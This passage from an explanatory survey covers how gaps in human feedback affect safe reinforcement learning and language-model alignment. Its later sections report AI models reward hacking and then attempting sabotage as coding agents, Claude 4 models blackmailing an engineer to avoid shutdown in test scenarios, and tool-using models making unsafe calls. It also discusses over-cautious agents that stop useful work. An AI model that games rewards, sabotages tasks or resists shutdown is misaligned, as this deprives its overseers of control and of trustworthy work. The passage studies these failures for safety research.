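The realism term, λ log p, can exclude the cases that matter. Suppose a familiar trajectory has J = 1 and log p = −10, while an unfamiliar one has J = 3 and log p = −30. With λ = 0.05, their scores J + λ log p are 0.5 and 1.5, so the program selects the unfamiliar one for feedback. With λ = 0.2, the scores are −1 and −3, so it selects the familiar one. If the generative model gives a trajectory zero probability, the score is minus infinity for every positive λ and the program never selects it, so gaps in the model's coverage become gaps in the feedback.

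Setting λ to 0 isn't a general solution, because people have to understand what they are labelling. In the racing game, unconstrained searches produced trajectories that made no sense even when λ was high. The researchers therefore started each trajectory from a real state and made it follow the model's predictions, and the most realistic setting worked best.

In the box-pushing example, ReQueST could generate a query about a rug in a part of the room the robot had never entered, provided its model had learned what rugs look like. A model trained in rooms without painted floors would be unlikely to generate one. If the robot's camera didn't record the difference between paint and bare floor, the person couldn't see it in the generated picture either.

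Asking users about imaginary behaviour also helps less when the environment stays the same between training and use. When Reddy and colleagues tested the trap and digit tasks in their training environments, real trajectories were more useful, and ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods and sometimes did worse. All the users in these experiments were programs that labelled states correctly, so the tests do not measure how well people judge imaginary behaviour.

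Random exploration can cause harm while the generative model is still learning. Reddy and colleagues answer that one model can serve many later tasks, which spreads the harm across them, and they suggest safe demonstrations as an alternative. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) tests this alternative. Contractors explored a three-dimensional world from a first-person view for 160 hours, avoiding danger, and a neural network learned to simulate that world from the recordings. People then spent 10 hours rating simulated trajectories. The agent learned to collect objects with 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than a standard reinforcement learning agent, and nearly all of the remaining events were the contractors' mistakes.

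Therefore, 94% of the 170 hours of human work went into teaching the simulator how the world behaves, and only 6% into judging behaviour. Careful explorers also cause the same problem as careful demonstrators. Their recordings contain few examples of what happens inside a dangerous place, so the simulator has to extrapolate from safe experience, much as the transition model does when it extends corrections. In this object-collection task, it evidently extrapolated well enough for the agent to learn to avoid danger, but a hazard that looked or behaved unlike anything in the recordings would be a harder test.

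### Learning from recordings of bad behaviour

Sometimes examples of harm already exist, such as city recordings of drivers running red lights or user reports of toxic chatbot replies. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran) combines a small set of such "non-preferred" trajectories with a larger unlabelled set that contains both safe and unsafe behaviour. The agent never acts during training, and nobody labels individual steps.

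The difficulty is that an unlabelled run may be just as unsafe as a known bad one, so comparing single runs can mislead the cost model. SafeMIL compares groups instead. It draws K runs from the bad set and K from the unlabelled set, and gives each group B the score

Score(B) = (1/K) Σ Σ γᵗ ĉ(sₜ, aₜ),

where ĉ is the learned cost of a step, γ discounts later steps, and the sums run over the steps of every run in the group. Training adjusts ĉ so that the bad group gets the higher score.

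If a share α of the unlabelled runs is safe, a group of K contains at least one safe run with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᴷ. At α = 10%, the probability is 10% for a single run, 81% for 16 runs and 99.9% for 64. But one safe run among 64 lowers the group's average only slightly. If unsafe runs are all about equally bad, the expected difference between the two groups' averages is α times the difference between an unsafe run and a safe one, whatever the group size. Larger groups help by averaging out the variation between runs. In a simulated swimming task, safety improved as the groups grew from 1 run towards 128 and then levelled off.

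The agent then imitates the unlabelled runs, weighting each one by e^(−cost/β). With β = 2, a run with a predicted cost of 2 gets about seven times the weight of a run with a predicted cost of 6. The weighting can only select from recorded behaviour, so if the driver ran the red light in every unlabelled run, no choice of weights would teach the car to stop.

With 50 bad runs and 200 unlabelled ones, SafeMIL was safer than every comparison method in three tasks with speed limits and in one of three navigation tasks. It was competitive in the other two navigation tasks, although an older preference-based method was safer in one. The paper's summary reports that SafeMIL's median result was 3.7 times better than the best comparison method's.

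A second method by Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, allows the unlabelled runs to vary in how much harm they do, instead of treating each as good or bad. It also trains the cost model to represent nearby steps of the same run similarly, which produced safer policies than training without this constraint. The agent then imitates the unlabelled data while reducing its predicted long-term cost, so it can depart from the recorded actions where a different one looks safer. This also exposes the agent to the cost model's errors on actions that are not in the data.

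Burnwal and colleagues report that OSIL was nearly 2.8 times better than the best comparison method across six simulated tasks. They did not compare it with SafeMIL, so the figures of 2.8 and 3.7 cannot be used to rank the two.

In a navigation task, OSIL's performance fell gradually as the researchers reduced the number of bad examples from 50 runs to 20, 10 and 5, although it stayed ahead of the other methods. They attribute the decline to fewer examples covering fewer kinds of bad behaviour. If there were ten equally common kinds, 50 random examples would miss an average of 0.05 kinds, and 5 examples would miss about 5.9.

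Real collections of failures are unlikely to be random. Traffic cameras record red-light offences only at the junctions where they are installed, and user reports contain only the harms that users noticed. The learned cost may also reflect any other difference between the two sets. If most of the bad runs took place at night, the model could assign a cost to darkness. OSIL still worked in the researchers' tests when some of the bad examples were wrongly labelled, but random labelling errors are a milder problem than a category of harm that nobody recorded. OSIL also needs a large number of unlabelled runs that perform the task well, which Burnwal and colleagues name as its key limitation.

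### What each strategy requires

None of these papers tests all the strategies on the same task, so their results do not rank the strategies. The strategies differ more clearly in what they require of the people who use them.

| Strategy | Human work | Risk during collection | Other requirements | Where gaps can remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | An expert labels every state the agent reaches, in every round | High, because the agent acts on its own mistakes | A policy that can fit all the labels | Places that none of the agent's policies reach |
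| Corrections with extended labels | Someone watches every run and can take over | Low if the person reacts in time | A transition model, from corrected runs or a simulator | Dangers that the transition model predicts wrongly |
| Novelty-based selection | An evaluator labels unfamiliar runs between rounds | High outside a simulator, because the agent enters new states before it asks | A code that separates safe states from dangerous ones | Untried actions and brief dangers |
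| Adaptive choice of states and formats | People answer in several formats; corrections need supervision | Low for questions about described states | A list of states and the features that determine harm | Harm that varies within a cluster |
| ReQueST | People label invented trajectories; in the 3D version they also explore | None while people label, but exploration for the generator can cause harm | A generative model of the environment | Anything the generator cannot produce |
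| Learning from bad examples | Someone identifies a small set of bad runs | No new risk, because the harm has already happened | Recorded failures and many recordings of competent behaviour | Kinds of harm missing from the recordings |

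## How should an agent act where gaps remain?

Even well-planned feedback leaves some states where the learned penalty is little more than a guess. An agent that reaches such a state can plan for the worst penalty its evidence allows, or it can hand the decision to a person. Planning for the worst can stop useful work, and asking takes somebody's time. Both options require the agent to recognise that its penalty is unreliable.

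### Treating the designer's reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward for a robot on dirt paths and grass may never think about lava, so the reward can give lava an arbitrary value if the robot later meets it. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the surroundings the designer had in mind, rather than as a definition of what the designer wants everywhere.

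In their model, the reward for a trajectory is w · φ, where φ lists features, such as the number of cells of each terrain, and w gives each feature a weight. The designer knows the true weights w* only implicitly and writes down approximate weights w̃. The robot assumes that the designer chose w̃ with probability proportional to

e^(β w* · φ̃),

where φ̃ is the average feature list of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training world, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the robot a distribution over w*.

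If the training world has no lava, the entry for lava in φ̃ is 0. Every possible lava weight then explains the designer's choice equally well, so the written reward doesn't change what the robot believes about lava. Its beliefs about grass do become more precise, because the training world contains grass.

Suppose the robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely, and a shortcut across one lava cell saves 4 moves, each with a reward of −1. The average weight is 0, so a robot that plans with the average takes the shortcut. A risk-averse robot plans with the worst weight, −10, and takes the long route because the shortcut's total reward would be 6 lower.

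Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of possible weights and choose the route with the best worst case. The planner can look for the worst weights for the route as a whole or separately at each step. The stepwise version was much more robust in their tests. They suggest this is because, for each terrain, it needs only one sample that rates that terrain as bad, whereas the whole-route version needs a single sample that is right about every terrain.

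The planner also needs a reference point. If the designer's encoding happens to give one action a feature list of zeros, that action's reward is 0 under every weight, so a worst-case planner will choose it unless the alternative is better under every weight. The best reference in their tests was the average feature list from training, which makes the robot prefer routes like those it took during training.

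### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also contained 5% lava. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava, and compared a robot using their method with one that took the written reward literally.

In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for lava, but the training maps contained no evidence about its weight. In another, two sensors gave matching readings for every terrain in training but conflicting readings for lava, which one classed as grass and the other as the target. The risk-averse robot touched lava less often than the literal one in both versions. In the second, it went to the target that both sensors identified correctly.

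Two harder versions removed the lava feature and described each cell with 50 numbers. When the designer's reward was a linear function of these numbers, the robot still avoided lava, because lava produced unfamiliar readings. The task was much harder when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had to give lava one of these labels, and it had a good chance of labelling at least one lava cell as the target.

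These tests used artificial rewards, some chosen at random, so they don't show how well the model describes the mistakes people make. The method also requires the robot to know which surroundings the designer had in mind.

### Pessimism with learned rewards

An agent that learns a reward from human feedback can measure how much evidence it has for each prediction. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study feedback in which people say which of two or more actions they prefer. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The agent estimates the weights θ̂ from n comparisons, then chooses the policy with the highest value of

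θ̂ · (φ_π − v) − f × ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ_π − v)‖.

The first term is the policy's estimated reward, where φ_π is its average feature list and v is a reference list. The second term is the confidence width. The matrix Σ records how the compared actions differed, so the width is large for a policy whose features people have rarely compared. The factor f shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation defined when some features have no data.

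The same idea works for penalties, except that the agent adds the confidence width instead of subtracting it. Suppose an agent has to cross either a familiar surface with a known penalty of 3 or an unfamiliar one with an estimated penalty of 0 and a confidence width of 5. If it trusts the estimate, it takes the unfamiliar surface, but if it is pessimistic, it compares 3 with 0 + 5 and takes the familiar one. Pessimism reduces the agent's penalty by 2 if the unfamiliar surface's true penalty is 5, but increases it by 3 if the true penalty is 0.

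If the width is proportional to 1/√n, the agent would need about 2.8 times as many labels to bring it below 3. But an agent that always takes the familiar surface collects no labels on the other one, so it could keep losing 3 on every run.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives a similar example for language models. In it, one action's estimated reward is slightly higher than another's but much less certain, and standard training still prefers that action.

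Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which an agent that maximises the estimated reward provably loses at least 0.1 on average for every sample size n above 1. With high probability, the pessimistic agent's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

### What coverage does pessimism still need?

The pessimistic agent's guarantee is a bound proportional to the confidence width of the best policy. The feedback therefore has to cover the features of the best policy, but not those of bad policies. If the best policy depends on a feature that no comparison tested, more comparisons of the same kind do not shrink the bound.

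This requirement is weaker than for an agent that treats its estimates as correct, which needs feedback on both the route it will choose and the best route. If the pessimistic penalty is never lower than the true one, the agent can cause avoidable harm only by overestimating the penalty of the best route.

In the example with three routes, the robot's usual route crosses a rug with a known penalty of 10, another crosses unlabelled paint, and the longest is clean. A pessimistic robot also assigns the paint a penalty of 10. If its feedback covers the clean route and the slack allows it, the robot takes that route and does no harm. If its feedback covers only the rug, it assigns all three routes a penalty of 10 and takes the shortest, over the rug.

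Demonstrations by a careful person therefore suit a pessimistic agent better than one that assumes unlabelled actions are safe. The demonstrations contain few examples of danger, but they show a safe route, and a pessimistic agent avoids anything they don't show.

The choice of reference also affects coverage. Suppose two actions have feature lists (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives evidence about the second feature but none about the first, which they share. The width for the first action can be arbitrarily large when measured from zero, even though the shared feature doesn't affect the choice, but it is at most 1 when measured from the other action. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature list in the data as the reference.

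Their method isn't directly usable when the reward model is a neural network, so they suggest approximations, such as penalising a policy for moving too far from the one that existed before training.

### Recent tests of uncertainty-aware models

Recent work on language models puts these ideas into practice. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train separate models of helpfulness and harm, then apply caution twice. During training, the average predicted harm plus a safety margin has to stay below a limit. Afterwards, the program scores m new responses with the harm model and calculates an upper bound on the average,

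mean + t × s/√m,

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and t depends on the required confidence. If the bound is above 0, the program returns "No Solution Found" instead of the new model, and the developer can go back to the old one.

The cautious test can reject a model that would pass with more evidence. Suppose the average score is −0.10, the standard deviation is 2 and the required confidence is 95%. With 400 responses, the bound is about 0.065, so the model fails. With 1,600 responses and the same average, the bound is about −0.018, so it passes.

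Chittepu and colleagues applied the method to three small language models. They report that it produced safe models with high probability and could improve both harmlessness and helpfulness over earlier methods. However, the bound accounts only for chance variation in the test sample. If the harm model gives a dangerous kind of response a low harm score, the test will accept such responses, and a larger sample won't correct the error.

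Other researchers focus on measuring uncertainty. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes earlier methods that train several reward models or use lower confidence bounds. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for a model that predicts a distribution of rewards instead of a single score. The program then uses this distribution to calculate an adjusted reward for training.

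Better uncertainty estimates do not by themselves show that an agent will behave more safely. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) adds a calibrated uncertainty to each predicted reward and gives uncertain predictions less influence on training. On three sets of human preferences, its estimates identified reliable predictions better than those of other methods. The paper leaves broader tests of the resulting policies to future work. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares uncertainty estimates without training a policy, so that the details of training do not obscure the quality of the estimates. So neither evaluation measures how much safety an agent gains, or how much performance it loses, by acting on the estimates.

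### When is it worth asking for help?

When an agent must choose between a known penalty of 3 and an uncertain one, asking a person can be better than either caution or trust. Suppose the penalty for the unfamiliar surface is equally likely to be 0 or 5, and a person can tell the agent which it is, but asking adds a penalty of c.

| True penalty of the unfamiliar surface | Trust the estimate | Be pessimistic | Ask first |
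|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 + c |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 + c |
| Average | 2.5 | 3 | 1.5 + c |

Asking is the best choice on average if c is less than 1. It can also be worthwhile when c is higher if the agent will use the answer again.

For an agent that predicts blind spots, the rule is to ask when the expected cost of an error is higher than the cost of asking. If p is the probability that the agent's action is unacceptable, L is the cost of the error and c is the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

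pL > c, or p > c/L.

If an error causes a loss of L = 100 and a question causes a loss of c = 1, the agent should ask whenever p, its probability of error if it acts without asking, is above 1%. This assumes that the person always answers correctly. If the person errs with probability q, the agent should ask when (p − q)L > c.

The blind-spot experiments instead set the threshold from the estimated share of states that are blind spots. If that share is 5%, the agent flags about 5% of states, even if asking takes so little effort that the agent should ask far more often. Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain that their classifiers gave equal weight to a missed blind spot and an unnecessary question. They suggest choosing a different threshold when errors do more harm, but give no formula.

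Their predicted probability also means something different from p, because a single dangerous situation makes an observation a blind spot, however rare that situation is. If one big white vehicle in 50 is an ambulance, "big white vehicle" is certainly a blind spot, but the agent errs in only 2% of encounters. If the penalty is 100 for an error and 1 for a question, the expected penalty for not asking is 2, so the agent should ask. If the penalty for an error is only 20, the expected penalty falls to 0.4 and the agent should act without asking.

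Repeating rare examples during training also distorts the predicted probabilities. Suppose 2% of the examples are blind spots, and the program copies them until they make up half. A prediction of 50% then means a real probability of 2%, and a prediction of about 33% means a real probability of 1%. An agent that applied a 1% threshold to the uncorrected predictions would ask far too often.

The rule also considers only one decision at a time. In Flappy Bird, questions in harmless early states kept the agent away from later danger, so their value was higher than pL.

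*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives theoretical support for an agent that asks a mentor for help when a state is too far from any it has experienced. Under standard assumptions, the agent performs nearly as well as the mentor and gradually needs less help, even when some mistakes cannot be undone.

A model that decides when to ask for help can have gaps in its own training data. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) compares training such a model on every state the researchers had collected with training it only on states along the best policy's route. Training on every collected state gave a higher success rate and kept the amount of help closer to what the researchers expected.

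### When the person has blind spots too

*Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the helper is always right. In one example, a car has learned to drive in a simulator with cars and trucks but no ambulances. The helper recognises ambulances but is not comfortable driving near large trucks. Real roads have both ambulances and large trucks, so the program has to predict where the car and the helper will each make mistakes.

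1. The program learns to predict the person's actions from demonstrations and identifies the features that help it do so. It keeps those that the agent ignored in the simulator, unless they add nothing to the features the agent already uses.
2. In simulator states, the program assumes that the agent is right. If the action it predicts for the person is much worse, it labels the state a blind spot for the person.
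3. In demonstration states where the two disagree, the program checks for one of the ignored features. If one is present, it labels the state a blind spot for the agent. Otherwise, it attributes the mismatch to a mistake by the person.
4. The program trains one random forest to predict the agent's blind spots and another to predict the person's. The agent acts if its own probability is no higher than the person's, and otherwise the person acts.

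The third step reduces false labels from action mismatch because it counts a mismatch against the agent only when the person may have responded to something the agent ignores.

The program must also estimate how common each kind of blind spot is in the real world, where it has no data. Let a, h and b be the shares of states in which only the agent errs, only the person errs, and both can act safely. The program assumes that h/(h + b) equals the share of blind spots it found for the person in the simulator, and that a/(a + b) equals the share it found for the agent in the demonstrations. If it found 20% in both cases, then a and h are each about 17% and b is about 67%.

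In simulated driving and a version of Catcher, this method earned much more reward than the agent or the simulated person alone, and almost as much as an ideal hand-off policy trained in the real-world version of the task. Selecting the right features was essential. When the simulator had green trees and the real world had red ones, a version that used every feature treated the red trees as a sign of danger, so it always gave the person control and did no better than the person alone.

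When the simulated person also made random mistakes, the method's reward fell, but by less than the alternatives' rewards. The method also did better than the "ideal" policy, which was trained on the assumption that the person made no random mistakes.

The hand-off rule does not provide a safe option for states where the agent and the person are both likely to fail. If the agent's probability of a blind spot is 80% and the person's is 90%, the agent acts. The method's estimates also assume that the two have no shared blind spots. Some driving situations had so many ambulances nearby that neither the agent nor the person may have had a safe action available. The rule also doesn't account for the drawbacks of switching, such as the time a real driver needs to take over.

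The helper can also be another program. In *When to ASK* (2026), an uncertain agent gets guidance from a language model. This saves human time, but the language model can have its own blind spots.

### How caution can stop useful work

A risk-averse robot avoids unfamiliar things whether they are harmful or not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. If the planner uses the starting state as its reference, the robot may not move at all when it is very uncertain. The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to solving this.

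Long tasks make the problem worse. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) criticises methods that multiply the probabilities that each step is safe. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being safe, the product is only 37%, so the method treats the whole run as probably unsafe. One unfamiliar step can have the same effect, even if the agent could return to safety on the next. But a high enough reward can make these methods favour a route through states whose safety is uncertain.

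Their own method evaluates each step separately. The agent receives the task reward in states that resemble the demonstrations. Elsewhere, it receives a penalty, and training pushes the value of its actions below that of a similar demonstrated step. An action in an unfamiliar state can still have a fairly high value if it leads back to familiar states, so the agent can learn to recover.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) offers a way for an agent to keep learning while being cautious. The agent has a fallback policy known to be safe, and it tracks the harm it has done so far. Before each action, it adds to that harm a pessimistic estimate of the harm that would follow if it took the action and then switched to the fallback. If the total exceeds a fixed budget, it switches at once. For example, with a budget of 10 and past harm of 4, the agent would switch if the estimate were 7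 but could continue if it were 5. As the agent collects data, the estimate becomes less pessimistic, so the agent can explore further.

Caution can substantially reduce an agent's reward. Chirra and colleagues' four-legged robot, for example, committed fewer violations but earned about a quarter less reward.

### When the agent is confident and wrong

Neither pessimism nor asking is reliable if the agent cannot represent the feature that makes a state dangerous. Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn that uncertainty estimates are then misleading, because the agent can be highly confident where it is wrong.

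For example, suppose one in 50 big white vehicles is an ambulance, and the car that cannot tell them apart predicts an average penalty of 0.2 for driving on. After 10,000 independent labels, a 95% upper confidence bound on that average is only about 0.22. A pessimistic car that used this bound would therefore drive on past an ambulance almost as readily as one that ignored uncertainty.

Asking for help in unfamiliar states fails for the same reason. The mentor-based method measures the distance between states, and the distance between an ambulance and a familiar white van is 0 if the two look identical to the car. Inverse reward design avoided lava in the harder tests because the sensor readings for lava were different. If they had matched the readings for dirt, the robot would have had no reason to be uncertain.

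The joint-execution method also requires the agent to detect some sign of the danger. It assumes the agent can perceive useful features but has learned to ignore them. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of an imperfect feature that identifies 30% of ambulances. The program could learn to give the person control in those cases, but the agent would still drive past the other 70%.

A blind-spot model can help even without such a feature, because a single "unacceptable" label is enough to make the car ask about every big white vehicle. It would ask roughly 50 questions for each ambulance, which is worthwhile if the penalty is 1 for a question and 100 for an error, but not if the penalty for a question is 3. If none of the labels involves an ambulance, the model gives the car no reason to ask.

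A person who watches the whole journey can stop the car without waiting for it to ask. This protection doesn't depend on what the car can represent, but it requires the constant supervision that selective questions are meant to avoid.

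## Does the same bias affect language models trained on human feedback?

Language models can have the same bias, because people rate only some of the situations a model will later encounter. A model trained mostly on conversations may refuse a harmful request in chat but carry out a similar request through a software tool. Such failures can also have other causes, and language models can generalize to new settings far better than the grid-world agents could.

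### Conversations as states

| Box-pushing robot | Language model |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt and everything since, including replies, tool calls and their results |
| Action | The next reply or tool call |
| States with feedback | The prompts and responses that people rated |
| Penalty function | Part of a reward model, or of the trained model itself |

A tool call is a structured request, such as an instruction to transfer money, that another program executes. A reward model is a network that learns to score responses from human ratings. Usually a person sees two responses to the same prompt x and picks the better one. The standard assumption is that they prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

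σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and r is the reward. If the rewards differ by 1, the person picks the better response 73% of the time.

In ordinary chat, mismatch between the dataset and the requests that matter is a bigger problem than dependence between samples. A dataset of unrelated questions is close to an independent sample, but it may still leave out those requests. With agents, dependence is a problem again because each step of a task includes the whole history before it.

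The analogy with the robot is weakest in generalisation. A designer chose the two features that the robot's penalty model used. A language model learns from a vast amount of text before anyone rates its answers, so it may recognise a fraudulent transfer in a tool call even if all the rated examples were conversations. Almost no long response appears word for word in the feedback, so a coverage ratio for exact responses is of little use. The feedback has to cover the features the model relies on, which nobody knows exactly.

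### Does a refusal in chat carry over to actions?

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested five open models on 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote each request in three versions: one for plain chat, one for a model with tools, and one that also pressured the model to comply. A program classed a tool call as unsafe if the call broke one of 20 rules, for example by requesting protected data or leaving out a required approval. The last two columns of the table cover only the harmful requests the model had refused in chat.

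| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls with tools | Unsafe calls with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low rate is misleading. Safety reminders in each model's standing instructions reduced the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

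The tool-use prompts named specific tools and the chat prompts did not, so differences in wording may explain part of the gap. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by using identical prompts with and without tools. Some models that followed the safety rules in text broke them once they had tools.

Neither result proves that missing feedback is the cause, because neither study varied what the models were trained on. Gupta and colleagues measured a pattern of activity inside the models that is associated with refusing. This activity was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and weaker activity predicted unsafe tool calls in all five. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

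*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) comes closer to testing the training data. In 33.6% of the harmful tool calls it examined, the model had written a refusal in the same turn. The researchers then trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. None of these examples included a tool call. The training made three models less willing to make harmful calls without changing their behaviour on the harmless requests tested. In other models, the training did not transfer cleanly to tool calls. This was a pilot with one training run per model, but it suggests that feedback on chat can sometimes affect actions that nobody rated.

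### Safety training that covered only chat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model information about reward hacks, which are ways to score well on a task without doing it. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic uses for its own models. The model learned to cheat on these tasks. It also began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to, and attempted sabotage when it worked as a coding agent. Attempts to correct the problem only partly worked.

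The researchers next applied standard safety training with chat-like prompts. The model then behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, in which a model acts through tools over many steps. More varied safety training was an effective remedy.

Coverage can explain why the repair was incomplete, but the fault itself came from the coding tasks. Another remedy shows that coverage isn't the whole explanation. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misbehaviour. The tasks were the same, so the model must have generalised from them differently.

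In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations: safety training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, the behaviour had spread from other training, or safety training had left a similar gap in coverage. It concludes that the gap was largely responsible. The vast majority of the safety data at the time was ordinary chat without agentic tool use.

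They suggest that in such a gap the model falls back on what it learned from text before safety training, including science fiction about dangerous AI. A language model's default is therefore whatever its earlier training text makes likely, rather than "safe until someone reports harm" or "forbidden unless the expert did it". One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

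Their evidence against the other two explanations is less complete. They point out that the improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, and that even a baseline model improved. But this test used only training environments designed to reduce harm, so it could not show whether training on coding or other skills had caused the problem, as such training did in the experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues.

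If coverage were all that mattered, examples close to the test should have worked best. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a temptation similar to the one in the test and did not give in.

| Training data | Size | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar temptations, resisted | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar temptations, resisted with ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
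| The same kind of data, scaled up | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About the same as the row above |

The advice data consisted only of chats in which the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma. Yet it matched the results of a dataset 28 times as large that resembled the test. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step where Claude rewrote each answer to fit its written principles, the rate was 19%.

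These results weaken the view that gaps in the training data are the only cause, but they also show the danger of training only on the situations known to be missing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on artificial temptations of this kind and almost never used blackmail in the test. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training, so its good test score was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

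The experiment closest to the painted-floor problem changed only the setting of the feedback. The researchers added descriptions of tools, which were never needed, and more varied standing instructions to chat-based training environments, but kept the users' requests the same. Models trained partly in these environments improved faster on the agentic tests. The researchers call the reduction in misbehaviour substantial in the report's introduction, and the improvement small but significant in the results section. Because tools and instructions changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Plausibly, the model had previously received safety feedback only when no tools were present, so its good behaviour had come to depend partly on their absence.

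### Why fresh responses can beat a fixed dataset

Developers can train a model on a fixed set of human comparisons or keep generating new responses as the model changes. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses coverage to explain why the second approach often works better.

The fixed approach they analyse is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. If π_ref is the model before this training and π is the model being trained, DPO treats

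β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

as the reward of response y, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. The number β controls how strongly training keeps π close to π_ref. The training formula includes only responses in the dataset, so it puts no direct limit on the probability of any other response.

Suppose the original model gives only responses A and B, each half the time, and people like them equally. With β = 0.1, the trained model could give each a probability of about 45.2%. The implied reward for each would be wrong by only 0.01, and the model would still predict every comparison between them correctly. But the remaining 9.5% of the probability could go to response C, which nobody has rated and which might be harmful.

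Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail in this way unless the original model covers every response that any candidate model might produce. With that coverage, DPO's loss is at most of order C√ε, where ε is the average squared error in reward and C is the coverage ratio of the worst-covered candidate model. Actual language models assign every response some probability, so C is finite, but it can be enormous.

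The alternative they analyse starts by fitting a reward model to the same fixed comparisons. The language model then generates fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and training penalises the language model for moving away from π_ref. Because training measures this distance on fresh responses, it would detect the model starting to produce C. The distance is at most 2R′/β, where R′ is the largest reward the reward model can give. The original model then only has to cover candidates within that distance. The ratio can still be very large for some of them, and the bound is useful only if the ratio is reasonably small.

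The fresh responses in this analysis help by keeping the model near the responses that people have rated, but they add no new human judgement. Song and colleagues tested their effect separately with a method called HyPO, which uses fresh, unlabelled responses to add a penalty to DPO for moving away from the original model. In a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, judged by GPT-4, HyPO's win rate was 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO. The HyPO model also stayed closer to the original.

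DPO learns from the original model's outputs, but the trained model has to act on its own. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) tries to correct this mismatch without collecting new responses, by reweighting the fixed data to estimate results for the trained model's own outputs. As with the robot, reweighting can't recover information about responses missing from the data.

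A different approach is to collect new comparisons in each round. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses how coverage changes as the model is updated. If the first batch of comparisons is large enough, the updated model is closer to the best one, and its next responses are more informative. The number of comparisons needed to reach an error of ε then grows in proportion to C log(1/ε). With a fixed dataset from the original model, it can grow in proportion to C/ε². At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the two approaches need 2.3C and 100C comparisons respectively.

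The theory assumes accurate comparisons and a model that can represent the best policy. In the experiments, a reward model supplied the labels, so fresh labels could repeat its mistakes. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters started with a length-adjusted win rate of 32.0%. Three passes over fixed data raised this to 41.3%. With fresh responses, it reached 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three, so the advantage appeared only once the model had changed. Kim and colleagues also prove that mixing fresh responses with a carefully designed sample can work in two rounds regardless of the original model's coverage, so fixed data is not always a handicap if it is chosen to cover the relevant features.

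Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, argue that fresh responses do not explain the whole advantage. They note that if both approaches start from the same comparisons, a reward model fitted to those comparisons cannot add information about what people prefer, yet repeated training with fresh responses still does better.

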